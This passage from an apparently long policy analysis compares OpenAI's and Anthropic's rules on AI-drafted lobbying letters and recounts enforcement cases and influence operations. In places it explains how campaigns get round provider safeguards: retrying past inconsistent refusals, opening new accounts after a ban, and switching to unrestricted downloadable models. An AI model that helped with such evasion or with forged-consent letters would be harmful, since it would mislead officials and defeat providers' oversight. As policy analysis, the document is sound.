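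Wilson's clients would benefit from looser rules, but he has a point. OpenAI could reply that a policy paper is internal work, while campaigns use posts to reach voters in bulk. Yet one post is not obviously "scaled", and OpenAI lists posts among its prohibited examples without mentioning a quantity. It also allows help with a speech that millions may hear, and lets campaigns use its tools for "everyday writing" without defining its limits. The rule is easiest to defend when applied to automated systems that write to thousands of people separately, and looks more arbitrary when applied to a staff member who wants one paragraph.

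### What OpenAI might mean by lobbying

The policy links the words "political campaigning" to more information, but not the word "lobbying". According to its subtitle, the help article explains which lobbying activities OpenAI prohibits, but the text mentions lobbying only in lists of things the policy covers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) don't define lobbying either, and the company's statement on the 2026 elections doesn't mention it.

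The car-wash campaign falls into this gap because a water board's vote on a rule involves no candidate, party or ballot measure. If the district instead put the rule to a public vote, and the trade association used an OpenAI model to write 10,000 emails urging residents to reject it, the help article would clearly prohibit that. When the board decides and the emails go to its members, whether the ban applies depends on a word that OpenAI hasn't explained.

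Lobbying, in the ordinary sense, includes both an association paying for letters to defeat a rule and a resident writing to the board on her own. If OpenAI bans "any use" for lobbying, the resident can't ask ChatGPT to fix the spelling in her letter. OpenAI almost certainly doesn't intend that. In its statement on the 2026 elections, it stresses that people should be able to use AI to "learn about, explore, and discuss political issues".

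OpenAI's policy doesn't refer to any legal definition of lobbying. A vendor might prefer one, such as the US tax rule for charities, under which the car-wash letters would not count as lobbying. But if vendors could choose the definition, the same letter would be allowed or prohibited depending on which law they picked.

OpenAI has removed its 2023 exception for grassroots advocacy but kept its ban on lobbying. This suggests that it now prohibits what it used to allow, because a rule needs an exception only for things it would otherwise cover. Vendors have a better argument in the 2023 exception itself, which may mean that OpenAI regarded grassroots advocacy and lobbying as different activities, so that the current ban doesn't cover grassroots campaigns. But if OpenAI had seen them that way, it wouldn't have needed the exception.

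The most sensible interpretation is probably that OpenAI applies the same test to lobbying as to campaigning, and objects to messages produced in bulk. Some evidence supports this. In 2023 the company told Semafor that it was building a classifier, an automated system that would flag requests for large volumes of text related to elections or lobbying. Its warning to the organisation generating political speeches also referred to the use of OpenAI's "scaled services" for campaigning or lobbying. Under this interpretation, the resident could use OpenAI's models to fix her spelling, but the association couldn't use them to produce 10,000 letters. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, so vendors can't be sure it is correct.

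### Which vendors need approval

The November 2026 policy brought back advance review for some businesses. A company must now get OpenAI's approval before running a "model-access intermediary platform" or any other service through which third parties directly access OpenAI's models. The 2025 policy had no such requirement. An application does not need approval "solely because" it uses a model to power its features.

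Most advocacy software of the kind described earlier seems to be exempt. If the car-wash vendor asks a supporter two questions and its software turns the answers into a letter, the supporter is using a feature of the vendor's product. But if the vendor gives the trade association's staff a login that lets them send the model any request, the association has direct access and the vendor needs approval. An open text box in the letter editor is harder to classify. If the vendor passes a client's instructions to the model unchanged, the client can do nearly everything direct access would allow, even if the vendor calls the box a writing assistant.

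The approval rule covers who can access the model and the lobbying ban covers how they use it, so a vendor must obey the ban with or without approval to resell access. OpenAI presumably worries that resellers hide who their customers are and what they use the model for. An advocacy vendor can also hide this, since OpenAI may not know which association is paying for a campaign, but the new rule doesn't require a review of the vendor for that reason.

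### The car-wash campaign under these rules

The table below marks a use as clearly barred if OpenAI prohibits it under any definition of "lobbying", clearly allowed if OpenAI has expressly permitted it, and unclear otherwise. The first five rows cover the four functions of advocacy software, with targeting split in two because OpenAI treats research on officials differently from profiling the public. The last four rows cover the ways a letter about the van on Mill Road could have been produced.

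| Use of an OpenAI model | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a supporter's answers into a letter | Unclear | Whether the supporter or the campaign counts as the author |
| Writing thousands of versions of one message | Unclear, probably barred | Whether the limit on scaled messages applies to lobbying |
| Summarising board members' public records for an internal memo | Clearly allowed | Permission for advocates to do internal research |
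| Sorting residents by personal traits or social behaviour | Clearly barred | A privacy rule against classifying people this way |
| Passing letters to software that emails the board | Unclear, probably barred | Whether the limit on distribution tools applies to lobbying |
| Edited letter | Unclear | The meaning of "lobbying" |
| Tick-box letter | Unclear, probably barred | The meaning of "lobbying", and whether the model invented any facts |
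| Name-list letter | Clearly barred | The ban on impersonation |
| Invented-person letter | Clearly barred | The ban on deceit |

OpenAI's privacy rule bars customers from using its models to rate or sort people by personal traits or social behavior, and the help article reminds campaigns of this. The rule could affect vendors more than they expect. A vendor that uses a model to pick out residents who seem easily angered would break it even if the vendor never sent a letter. But if the vendor sorts its list with an ordinary database and uses the model only for writing, the rule doesn't apply to the sorting.

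The edited letter is the hardest case, because two parts of the help article lead to different answers. OpenAI allows a model to help someone draft remarks that a person will deliver, which resembles a resident correcting a draft and sending it. But it prohibits individualized campaign messages for distribution, even after human review. The reviewer in that rule could be a campaign employee checking the output, not the person whose name is on the letter. A resident who rewrites half the text is more like an author than a reviewer. Still, the association chose the argument, paid for the software and arranged for 9,999 other people to do the same, so OpenAI could reasonably treat the whole operation as scaled messaging.

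The vendor has a weaker defence when supporters only tick boxes, because the model then chooses the final wording of the letter. If the model also invented the eleven years of visits, OpenAI's ban on deceit applies whether or not the campaign counts as lobbying.

Consent makes a clear difference only for the letters at the bottom of the table. OpenAI prohibits name-list and invented-person letters whether or not they count as lobbying, and would do so even if the association sent only ten instead of 10,000. A vendor with real supporters and good records of their consent has avoided impersonation, but it may still be breaking the ban on lobbying, and it cannot be sure from the published rules. Its safest course would be to ask OpenAI for a written exception before the campaign starts.

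## Anthropic's move from banning lobbying to banning deception

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would probably let a vendor write letters for supporters who had agreed to them, though it would not have two years ago. Until September 2025 it banned lobbying, in clearer and broader terms than OpenAI did. It then replaced the ban with rules against deception, and in November 2026 it explained how those rules apply to people who build and sell campaign tools.

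### Three versions of the rule

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) already listed lobbying as a prohibited business use. In May 2024, the company announced clearer definitions of lobbying and campaigning in an update to *Preparing for global elections in 2024*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on June 6, defines lobbying as acting "to actively influence the decisions of government officials, legislators, or regulatory agencies", including through direct communication with officials. A separate line bans promoting any "issue or position".

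That ban clearly covered the car-wash letters, which OpenAI's undefined word may or may not cover. It also covered a resident who wrote to the water board herself and asked Claude to fix her spelling. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists another version from later that June, but Anthropic restated the ban that October in *U.S. elections readiness* (2024). So if a vendor used Claude for the Southern California emails in early 2025, the vendor broke Anthropic's rules whether or not the residents had agreed.

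Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains why the company dropped the ban. Anthropic had thought a broad ban was appropriate while the effects of AI-generated content on democratic processes were unknown. Users then told the company that the ban also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic still described the risks as prominent, so its view of the ban's drawbacks seems to have changed more than its view of the danger.

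Those reasons don't fully explain the change. Anthropic could have let students write essays about lobbying and think tanks analyse bills while still banning bulk letters, which is roughly where OpenAI draws the line for election campaigns. The announcement gives no separate argument for allowing vendors.

Under the policy that took effect on September 15, 2025, customers could use Claude for lobbying and grassroots advocacy as long as they didn't rely on "false or fabricated information". They could not create political movements that misrepresented their source, scale or nature, or send officials bulk automated messages that hid their artificial origin. At least one of the disputed Bay Area emails dates from that November. If the vendor used Claude for that email, the resident's consent mattered to whether it broke the policy, which was not true in the Southern California case.

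Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12. *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but under separate headings for elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", covers both political and commercial deception, so a vendor can't avoid it by arguing that a rule about car washes isn't a political issue.

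| Subject | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Banned | Allowed unless based on false information | No separate rule |
| Promoting an issue or position | Banned | Allowed unless deceptive | Allowed unless deceptive |
| Bulk automated messages to officials | Banned as lobbying | Banned if they conceal their artificial origin | Banned if they conceal their artificial origin |
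| Personalized campaign targeting | No separate rule | Banned | No separate rule |
| Posing as someone else | Banned "without consent or legal right" | Banned "without consent or legal right" | Banned if it misleads people about who is speaking; no mention of consent |
| Hiding a campaign's sponsor | No separate rule | Banned for political movements | Banned for any message meant to influence officials or the public |

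The most important rule Anthropic deleted in 2026 was probably the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", whose removal Rijo noticed. Using Claude to sort supporters by interest and past activity, as CiviClick's software does, was risky under the 2025 rule and is now mostly permitted. Anthropic still prohibits scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behavior unless they have been notified or have consented. It also prohibits compiling profiles of people for sale without their agreement, but only if the profiles serve another prohibited purpose.

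Deleting the line about false lobbying material makes less difference. Under the 2025 policy, a letter containing a resident's made-up van and eleven years of made-up visits to Mill Road counted as advocacy using fabricated information. The letter is probably still prohibited. A vendor could now object that the van is not a claim about any policy, but Anthropic also prohibits deceptive information about a person, and the letter contains a false statement about the resident who supposedly wrote it.

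Anthropic's current rule no longer mentions consent, but it still doesn't make every AI-drafted letter impersonation. It concerns people who impersonate others in order to "falsely attribute content", and a letter that a supporter has authorised isn't falsely attributed to her. However, a vendor could previously cite the word "consent" in the rule, and now has to argue that the supporter's authorisation makes the attribution accurate.

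### The clauses that reach vendors

Anthropic's definition of users covers businesses that use its API, customers who reach Claude through a cloud company or authorised reseller, and the end users of products that include Claude. In the car-wash campaign, that means the vendor, any of the association's staff who use the software, and any supporter who types into the letter editor. A supporter who invented a story for the board would therefore break the policy herself. Anthropic also says it does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry", so it doesn't exclude a vendor just for working in advocacy.

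A campaign with willing supporters can still break the rule on sponsorship. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to misrepresent or "intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of messages meant to influence officials. The car-wash association could break this rule if it used Claude to hide its role, even if every resident had edited her letter.

It is hard to say when leaving out a sponsor's name becomes concealment. People who write to officials don't normally mention who gave them a draft, so the omission is weak evidence of intent to deceive. An instruction telling the model never to mention the association would be much stronger evidence. The association could remove most of the doubt by printing its name on every letter or by telling the board about the campaign before the vote. Anthropic doesn't specify how much disclosure is enough.

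The rule on tools goes further because it can apply even when Claude writes no letters. It prohibits using Claude to "build, improve, maintain, or contribute to" software "designed to facilitate or enable deceptive campaigns", and the examples include astroturfing and "scaled impersonation". For example, a vendor might draft its letters with another company's model but use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to repair the program that signs them with names from a bought list. Anthropic could end the vendor's access to Claude because of that repair.

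Whether a tool breaks the rule depends largely on the words "designed to". The tool's purpose is a more sensible test than whether someone could misuse it, since any email program can send a false letter. Its features are the best evidence of that purpose. Software that signs letters for people nobody has contacted has no obvious honest use. But if a program sends nothing until a supporter has clicked, and saves a copy of what she saw, it is hard to describe as an impersonation tool, even if a client finds a way to abuse it.

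Automatic rewording is harder to judge because it can help real supporters avoid sending identical text, but it also makes an organised campaign look like thousands of people who thought of the same thing separately. CiviClick boasts that staff flag fewer of its AI-written messages as form emails, which means fewer are recognised as part of a campaign. Anthropic prohibits using fake personas or impersonation to mislead people about a message's origin or about "how widely a view is held". A vendor with 10,000 consenting supporters can reasonably argue that it isn't misleading anyone about the level of support, since the people and their number are real. Its argument is weaker on sponsorship if the rewording is meant to hide the organiser.

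Anthropic also prohibits using Claude to "market, sell, or solicit funding for" deceptive services. Taken literally, this covers a vendor that has Claude write its sales page but not one that writes the page itself. Both pages are useful evidence, because Anthropic can read them, whereas it can't look up who ticked a box on a vendor's website. An advertisement promising letters from people who had never been asked would show conclusively what the software was designed to do.

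### Whether a letter must mention AI

Anthropic prohibits automated messages to voters or officials "at scale that conceal their artificial origin". A board member who reads the sentence about the van on Mill Road above a resident's name can't tell that Claude wrote it. Read literally, the rule therefore requires each of the 10,000 letters to carry a label disclosing Claude's role. The policy's wording elsewhere gives this reading some support, because it prohibits concealing a sponsor only if the concealment is intentional, and the rule on automated messages has no such qualification.

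A better argument that a supporter needn't label a letter she has read and approved is that Anthropic states its disclosure requirements explicitly and has none for letters. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who receives legal or medical advice based on Claude's recommendation must be told that AI was involved. The 2024 policy prohibited "presenting results as human-generated", but the current policy doesn't include that phrase. The nearest current rule prohibits convincing people that they are "interacting with a human when they are not", and a board member who replies to the supporter will reach a human.

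"Artificial origin" could also refer to messages with no person behind them, as with a robocall. An edited letter started with software, but a resident adopted and sent it, so it is doubtful that the message is "automated". The tick-box letter fits the rule much better, because software wrote and sent it and nobody whose name is on it had read the final text.

Under the heading of fraud, Anthropic's policy also prohibits submitting "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution", which could cover a comment filed with a public agency. The rule is more likely aimed at schoolwork, because the equivalent line in 2024 was about plagiarism and academic dishonesty. The word "proper" also suggests that attribution is needed only where another rule or custom requires it.

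Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an answer. A cautious vendor could print "drafted with AI" at the foot of each letter. The label would cost nothing to add, but it may make the letters less valuable to the client, since some officials would presumably treat them as form emails.

### The car-wash campaign under Anthropic's rules

The table below applies Anthropic's November 2026 policy to the same uses as before. "Allowed" means no rule appears to prohibit the use, provided the association doesn't hide its sponsorship.

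| Use of the model | Anthropic | What decides it | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a supporter's answers into a letter | Allowed | The supporter supplied the content | Unclear |
| Writing thousands of versions of one message | Unclear | Whether real supporters approve them, and whether they conceal their artificial origin | Unclear, probably barred |
| Summarising board members' public records for an internal memo | Allowed | No rule against ordinary research | Clearly allowed |
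| Sorting residents by personal traits or social behaviour | Partly allowed | Scoring social behaviour requires notice or consent | Clearly barred |
| Passing letters to software that emails the board | Allowed if the letters are | No separate rule on distribution | Unclear, probably barred |
| Edited letter | Probably allowed | A real person adopted the text | Unclear |
| Tick-box letter | Unclear | Whether it needs an AI label, and whether the model invented any facts | Unclear, probably barred |
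| Name-list letter | Clearly barred | Impersonation | Clearly barred |
| Invented-person letter | Clearly barred | Fake personas | Clearly barred |

OpenAI and Anthropic agree about forged letters but disagree about honest ones. If OpenAI's objection to scaled messaging extends to lobbying, it applies to the 10,000 edited letters because of their number. For Anthropic, volume matters mainly when combined with concealment. Anthropic could therefore allow a campaign that OpenAI would ban, provided the vendor keeps good consent records and openly names its sponsor.

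Anthropic and OpenAI also seem to expect different behaviour from their models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, and gives "creating campaign content" as an example of a legitimate request. A model that refused such a request would score lower on the test. OpenAI bans its customers from producing campaign content at scale.

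Anthropic's policy is more explicit than OpenAI's about hidden sponsors and about building the tools. OpenAI could probably cover the same cases under its general ban on deceit, but Anthropic's policy makes it clearer to vendors that an accurate list of supporters doesn't excuse hiding the client.

### Other providers and downloadable models

Vendors can rent models from several other companies, whose rules have generally resembled Anthropic's current approach. Google's general policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, prohibited both impersonating someone to deceive and deceptively claiming that a person alone had created AI-generated content. Amazon's policy for its AI services prohibited intentional deception and unauthorised impersonation. Microsoft's code of conduct for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud prohibited claiming to speak for a person without explicit permission.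 Rules like these prohibit name-list letters but probably allow edited letters. Providers revise these policies about once a year, so a vendor would need to check the latest versions.

Anthropic's policy also covers vendors that use Claude through a cloud company. In 2024, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon and Google to detect election-related misuse on their platforms.

Usage rules are harder to enforce on downloadable models. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable computers can run it privately. The 2024 licence conditions for Meta's Llama 3 models prohibited users from impersonating people without consent or presenting the model's output as human-written. The second condition is stricter than anything in Anthropic's current policy, and might require a label even on an edited letter. But if the vendor runs Llama on its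 own machines, Meta doesn't receive the requests. It has no account to suspend, though it could sue for breach of the licence if it learned of one.

Other models come with no such conditions. The French company Mistral released its first model in 2023 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that places no limits on how people use the software. Elon Musk's company xAI did the same with its first Grok model in 2024. A vendor using either to write name-list letters would break none of the developer's rules, though it might well break the law. A 250-word letter about car washes doesn't require a particularly capable model. Even a strict provider policy therefore works best against vendors that prefer the convenience of a rented model or haven't thought about the alternative.

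### The choice between a ban and a deception rule

A broad ban on lobbying is easier for a provider to enforce than a ban on deception. A classifier can recognise from a letter's text that it urges a board to vote no, without any information about the person whose name is on it. The provider doesn't have to trust the vendor's account of how it got the names. A broad ban also covers campaigns whose deception nobody can detect, because it covers all lobbying campaigns.

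A ban on lobbying restricts people who are doing nothing wrong. The 2024 policy would have stopped a tenants' group from drafting a letter to its city council, or a resident with poor English from asking for help with one. A large company can hire people to do the same work, as Microsoft's allies did in 2001, so banning the cheap method may hurt small groups most. Forgers are already breaking a rule against impersonation. Banning lobbying as well gives the provider another way to catch them, but probably doesn't deter them much more.

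Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from a single week on the consumer version of Claude. In the United States, about 5.75 percent of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.002 percent involved requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. That is one violation for roughly every 2,900 political conversations. This ratio overstates how much legitimate use a lobbying ban would block, since many of those people were following the news or doing research, which Anthropic allowed even in 2024. It may also understate misuse, because vendors work through the API, which these figures don't cover, and because a request for a forged letter can look exactly like a request for an honest one.

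That last difficulty is the main weakness of a deception rule. In the April 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.7 handled all 600 requests appropriately and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8 percent. In longer simulated conversations based on influence operations, they scored 94 and 90 percent. The scores are good, but they measure how a model responds to requests that contain signs of harm, such as an attempt to generate election misinformation. A request to "write a 250-word letter opposing the car-wash rule" contains no such signs, whether or not a resident has agreed to sign the letter.

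Anthropic has partly compensated by requiring less proof. Its 2025 policy allowed it to act if it learned of a violation. As Rijo points out, it can now act if it suspects one. It can also start with a warning, an option that was in the 2023 policy but not the 2024 one. A records request that turned up several letters disowned by their supposed signers might not prove forgery, but it could reasonably justify suspicion. However, an honest vendor could lose access because a few supporters forgot what they had signed.

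A deception rule seems better than a ban on lobbying because it prohibits what misleads officials, but it needs a way to establish that supporters consented. A provider could require any vendor that sends bulk letters to record what each supporter saw and agreed to, and to produce a sample on request. An honest vendor would already have most of that information. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks for this in its published usage policy.

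## When OpenAI acted against vendors and campaigns, and when it did not

Without consent records, a provider has to detect a vendor's violations some other way. OpenAI has acted against at least four named builders of political tools, and all four had already told the public what they were building. Only one of them, FiscalNote, sells advocacy software. OpenAI didn't accuse any of them of sending officials letters in the names of people who hadn't consented.

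### FiscalNote's press release

In April 2023 FiscalNote announced that it had added ChatGPT to its advocacy software, VoterVoice. The software had sent over 371 million messages to elected officials the year before. The new feature, SmartCheck, made suggestions while a client's staff wrote a campaign email. It checked the length, the links and any words that might trigger a spam filter, and ChatGPT rewrote the subject line.

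In the original press release, FiscalNote promised to bring AI to the "multi-billion dollar lobbying and advocacy industry". It listed political parties among VoterVoice's customers and offered subject lines and text that would affect "individual policymakers". Semafor reports that OpenAI then told the company it couldn't advertise the use of ChatGPT for politics.

In the amended release, FiscalNote (2023) removed every mention of lobbying, including the one in the headline. It changed "political participation" to "grassroots participation" and dropped the references to political parties and individual policymakers. It also added an editor's note that limited SmartCheck to grassroots advocacy and ruled out using it to write to elected or appointed officials.

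OpenAI learned of the product from FiscalNote's own publicity, and the only known penalty was the edited press release. OpenAI didn't object to SmartCheck, although that was the feature that used ChatGPT. FiscalNote told Semafor it had never intended to break the rules and had deleted the text to "ensure clarity".

According to the editor's note, ChatGPT could help an association write an email asking its members to contact officials, but it could not help with the members' letters. OpenAI's 2023 exception for grassroots advocacy may have had the same limit. If so, the car-wash association could have used the model to recruit residents but not to write to the water board for them, even with their consent. But the wording is FiscalNote's, and it may describe the limits of one feature rather than OpenAI's rule.

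FiscalNote had also just become one of OpenAI's first "trusted partners", supplying legal and political data to ChatGPT users. That may have led OpenAI to respond more leniently, though it had little reason to suspend a feature it found acceptable. The relationship continued, and FiscalNote later launched a version of PolicyNote, its policy-tracking product, in OpenAI's app store.

OpenAI told Semafor that it used several methods to find violations. It was then building a classifier to detect large volumes of election or lobbying text. That classifier might well have missed SmartCheck, which asked ChatGPT for a few words at a time.

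### Delphi and the Dean Phillips chatbot

In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi, a start-up that makes chatbots that imitate real people. Delphi had built Dean.Bot for We Deserve Better, a super PAC (a group that can raise unlimited sums to support a candidate) backing Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. The bot talked to voters on a public website in a voice like Phillips's. The site had a disclaimer that the bot was an AI tool and might get things wrong.

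The order of events in Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) suggests that press attention prompted the suspension. After the Washington Post asked the super PAC about OpenAI's ban on campaigning, Matt Krisiloff, one of the PAC's founders, asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT in the bot with open-source technology. The newspaper published an article that mentioned the ban, and late on Friday, January 19, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account. Delphi took the bot offline, and it's unclear whether the company had already replaced the model. OpenAI suspended the account even though Krisiloff had once been chief of staff to its chief executive, Sam Altman.

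OpenAI accused Delphi of "knowingly" violating its rules against campaigning "or impersonating an individual without consent". Delphi replied that it had mistakenly believed a super PAC was allowed to clone the candidate it supported, and it apologised to OpenAI and the client. The mistake may have been honest, since OpenAI had rewritten its policy only nine days before the suspension, but the ban on campaigning was almost a year old by then. OpenAI didn't explain whether it had established that Phillips never consented, or whether the campaigning alone was enough to justify the suspension.

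OpenAI penalised the vendor, Delphi, because Delphi held the account. We Deserve Better, which had received $1 million from the investor Bill Ackman, lost only its chatbot, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips*. Delphi then changed its terms to bar all political organisations and individuals from its platform. Providers probably hope for this result, since the vendor now has to turn such clients away. Delphi could do that and stay in business, but an advocacy vendor that turned away everyone trying to influence government would have few clients left.

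### Two AI "candidates"

In June 2024 OpenAI cut off tools used by two candidates who were running for office with chatbots. Victor Miller, a library worker in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor promising to let VIC, a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's technology, make the decisions. Steve Endacott, the chairman of an AI company, ran for the British Parliament with AI Steve, a chatbot that answered voters' questions on his website. Kelly reports in *Mayor AI?* that OpenAI told CNN both uses broke its policy against political campaigning.

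Miller had tried to put VIC's name on the ballot. The Washington Examiner's *Wyoming mayoral candidate campaigns on having AI run the city* (2024) attributes OpenAI's action to news coverage of his candidacy. OpenAI hasn't explained how it learned of AI Steve, though Endacott was campaigning openly.

OpenAI first closed VIC to the public but left it working on Miller's own account, so he planned to take it to the library with a microphone and let voters question it there. On June 26 the company told him it was shutting down the bot altogether. Miller then built another one using a new account and a different email address. Thier (2024), in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*, reports that this second version worked identically and was still running after the August 20 election. Miller, who won 327 of the 11,036 votes, said OpenAI had not yet found him.

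OpenAI failed for eight weeks to stop a man it had already banned, even though he was campaigning under his own name and giving interviews about his chatbot. It may have decided that a candidate for mayor who had no chance of winning wasn't worth pursuing. But if it did want to keep him off its services, checking for a known email address was not enough.

### Tests of the chatbot

Journalists have also checked whether ChatGPT itself refuses political work. In August 2023 the Washington Post asked it to write a message encouraging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump, and a case to convince a city dweller in their twenties to vote for Biden. Engadget reports that ChatGPT immediately wrote both, five months after OpenAI banned targeted campaign material. Kim Malfacini of OpenAI told the newspaper that the company did not want to block harmless work by accident, such as campaign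 materials for disease prevention.

The Mozilla Foundation tried something similar after OpenAI rewrote the rule in January 2024. Its researchers used a ChatGPT Plus subscription to produce personalized campaign ads in about five minutes. They concluded that OpenAI appeared not to be enforcing its policy.

By 2026 ChatGPT refused some of these requests, but not reliably. The Washington Post tested it again that summer, and Slashdot reproduces long extracts from the report. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote several fundraising texts aimed at mothers for a female veteran running for office. When reporters tried the same prompt around the start of September, it declined to write political messages aimed at a demographic group. ChatGPT also wrote an email asking for donations to a specific candidate, then refused an identical request later the same day.

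The two reversals may have different causes. OpenAI had several weeks to tighten its safeguards against the fundraising texts, and the reporters' questions may have encouraged it to. The same-day reversal looks more like chance, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and can accept a borderline request once and refuse it the next time. The donation email was arguably borderline, since OpenAI's explanation of the ban refers to "scaled" messages and the reporters had asked for only one.

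Unreliable refusals would barely slow down a vendor, whose software can ask again. If a model randomly refused half of all requests for car-wash letters, the vendor would need about 20,000 requests to get 10,000 letters. At the Claude prices used earlier, the extra 10,000 prompts would cost about $8, plus a few dollars for the refusals. Refusals would matter much more if OpenAI used patterns of them to pick accounts for review. The newspaper tested ChatGPT rather than the API that vendors rely on, and its tests can't show whether OpenAI does this.

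### Candidates who pay OpenAI

The Washington Post's 2026 investigation also covered campaign finance disclosures, in which 39 congressional candidates and around 30 political action committees and parties reported paying for an OpenAI subscription during the election cycle. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700.

Paying for a subscription doesn't break OpenAI's rules, because the ban concerns what a campaign does with the model. OpenAI allows campaigns some uses, such as internal work, and a payment for those looks the same in a disclosure as a payment for banned ones. The amount is also weak evidence of how a campaign used the model. At $41 for 10,000 letters, the earlier estimate for a Claude model, $9,700 would pay for more than two million letters. It could also cover subscriptions for an office of staff who never write to voters.

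Some evidence suggests that most campaign use of AI is permitted. In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 57 percent of respondents used AI for work every day, up from 34 percent a year earlier, and they used it mainly for internal tasks. Eric Wilson, the Republican strategist who finds OpenAI's rules arbitrary, told the newspaper that people mostly use AI to write emails, advertisements and scripts. But consultants have a reason to understate any use that providers prohibit.

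Two candidates said in their filings that they used the subscription for advertising. They might have meant brainstorming slogans, which OpenAI allows, but the natural reading is that they made ads, which it prohibits. A third candidate reported using AI for personalized messages or synthetic media but didn't name the software. OpenAI could have found these filings in the same public records the reporters used. It doesn't appear to have announced any action against the two candidates who named it.

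### Publicity as a trigger

OpenAI may rely less on the press to enforce its rules than the public cases suggest. Outsiders usually hear of an enforcement action because a journalist has asked about it, and a vendor that receives a private warning has good reason not to disclose it. OpenAI's warning to the organisation that generated political speeches is a partial exception. It became public because a research paper reproduced it, and press coverage does not seem to have prompted the warning.

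OpenAI says it has improved its detection of violations and its enforcement since 2024, according to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*. It also set up a "war room" for the 2026 midterms, partly to stop people from using its models in ways that break its terms, according to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*. Without figures for how many campaigns or vendors OpenAI has warned or suspended, outsiders can't check whether enforcement against them has improved.

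To the extent that OpenAI relies on publicity, it gives customers a reason to hide what they are doing. FiscalNote got into trouble by putting ChatGPT and lobbying in the same headline. In Fox News' *Wyoming mayor's race sees AI candidate curveball*, Miller considered avoiding a violation by no longer formally declaring that he would vote as mayor with an AI bot. Wilson said of campaigns that "no one is going to go around saying, 'I'm using AI.'" A vendor can also advertise its AI tools without naming the company that supplies them. CiviClick has done this by describing its technology as a blend of several platforms, though not necessarily to hide its supplier.

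That may help to explain why no provider appears to have publicly suspended, banned or warned an advocacy vendor since the start of 2025. Anyone reading about Dean.Bot could learn that it ran on OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI had an account to suspend. The Southern California emails received plenty of coverage, but nobody has publicly linked a particular model to the campaign, and CiviClick denies using AI in it. A provider can't tell from that coverage whether its own model was involved, and would have to search its records for the vendor to find out.

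The lack of cases has more innocent explanations. Vendors may have obtained exceptions or changed their products after a private warning, and Anthropic has allowed honest advocacy campaigns since September 2025. OpenAI's recently announced political bans include covert foreign operations, such as the Russian accounts promoting a supposed think tank in its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). These bans don't show how OpenAI would treat a registered American company with paying clients.

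### Switching to another model

A banned builder can often continue with another company's model. Krisiloff asked for an open-source replacement before OpenAI had suspended anyone. Endacott's website stayed up without ChatGPT. Miller said he would move to Llama 3, Meta's downloadable model, but opened another OpenAI account instead.

An advocacy vendor would probably find it harder to return unnoticed than an individual chatbot user would, since it needs a business account and sends far more requests. It could more easily change providers, because its engineers can connect its software to another company's API or to a downloaded model, then adjust the instructions until the letters read well. A vendor that already uses several providers may only have to stop using one of them.

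The replacement doesn't have to be especially good. In an experiment Semafor reported in 2023, Cornell researchers sent more than 30,000 emails, some written by people and some by AI, to over 7,000 state legislators. The legislators were "only slightly less likely" to respond to the AI-generated ones. Their replies suggest that the AI's writing was good enough to pass as a constituent's, though they don't show that it changed anyone's mind. The AI in that experiment was weaker than models that anyone can now download and run without a provider's permission.

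A suspension can still disrupt a campaign if it comes at the right moment. Delphi lost its account four days before the New Hampshire primary, and Dean.Bot was still offline the day before the vote. If a provider cut off the car-wash vendor in the middle of its campaign, the vendor might not have a replacement working before the water board met. But a provider that waits for press coverage will probably act too late. The Los Angeles Times published its investigation of the Southern California emails more than six months after the air district's board had voted, and suspending an account doesn't undo the effect of letters that officials have already read.

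## What providers' threat reports show about influence for hire

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ investigators who look for misuse of their models, and they publish some of the cases in threat reports. Since the start of 2025, these reports have exposed several companies that sold fake public opinion to clients, including one that sold access to its software much as an advocacy vendor does. But no provider appears to have reported a vendor for sending officials letters falsely attributed to members of the public.

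### Two companies that sold influence

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. Anthropic uses the term for efforts to manipulate public debate, typically while hiding who is behind them. Private companies with paying clients ran two of the nine.

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, created about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. Its system sent Claude standard requests that set each article's format, length and number of links. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote real journalism to add a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 fake accounts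 posted comments.

Anthropic found LKM's account during a wider investigation of influence operations. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Investigators connected all 70 sites to a single operator through their shared hosting setup. Anthropic banned the agency and gave other companies details to help them recognise the network. It suspected that one or more clients had a stake in the conflict but couldn't confirm who they were.

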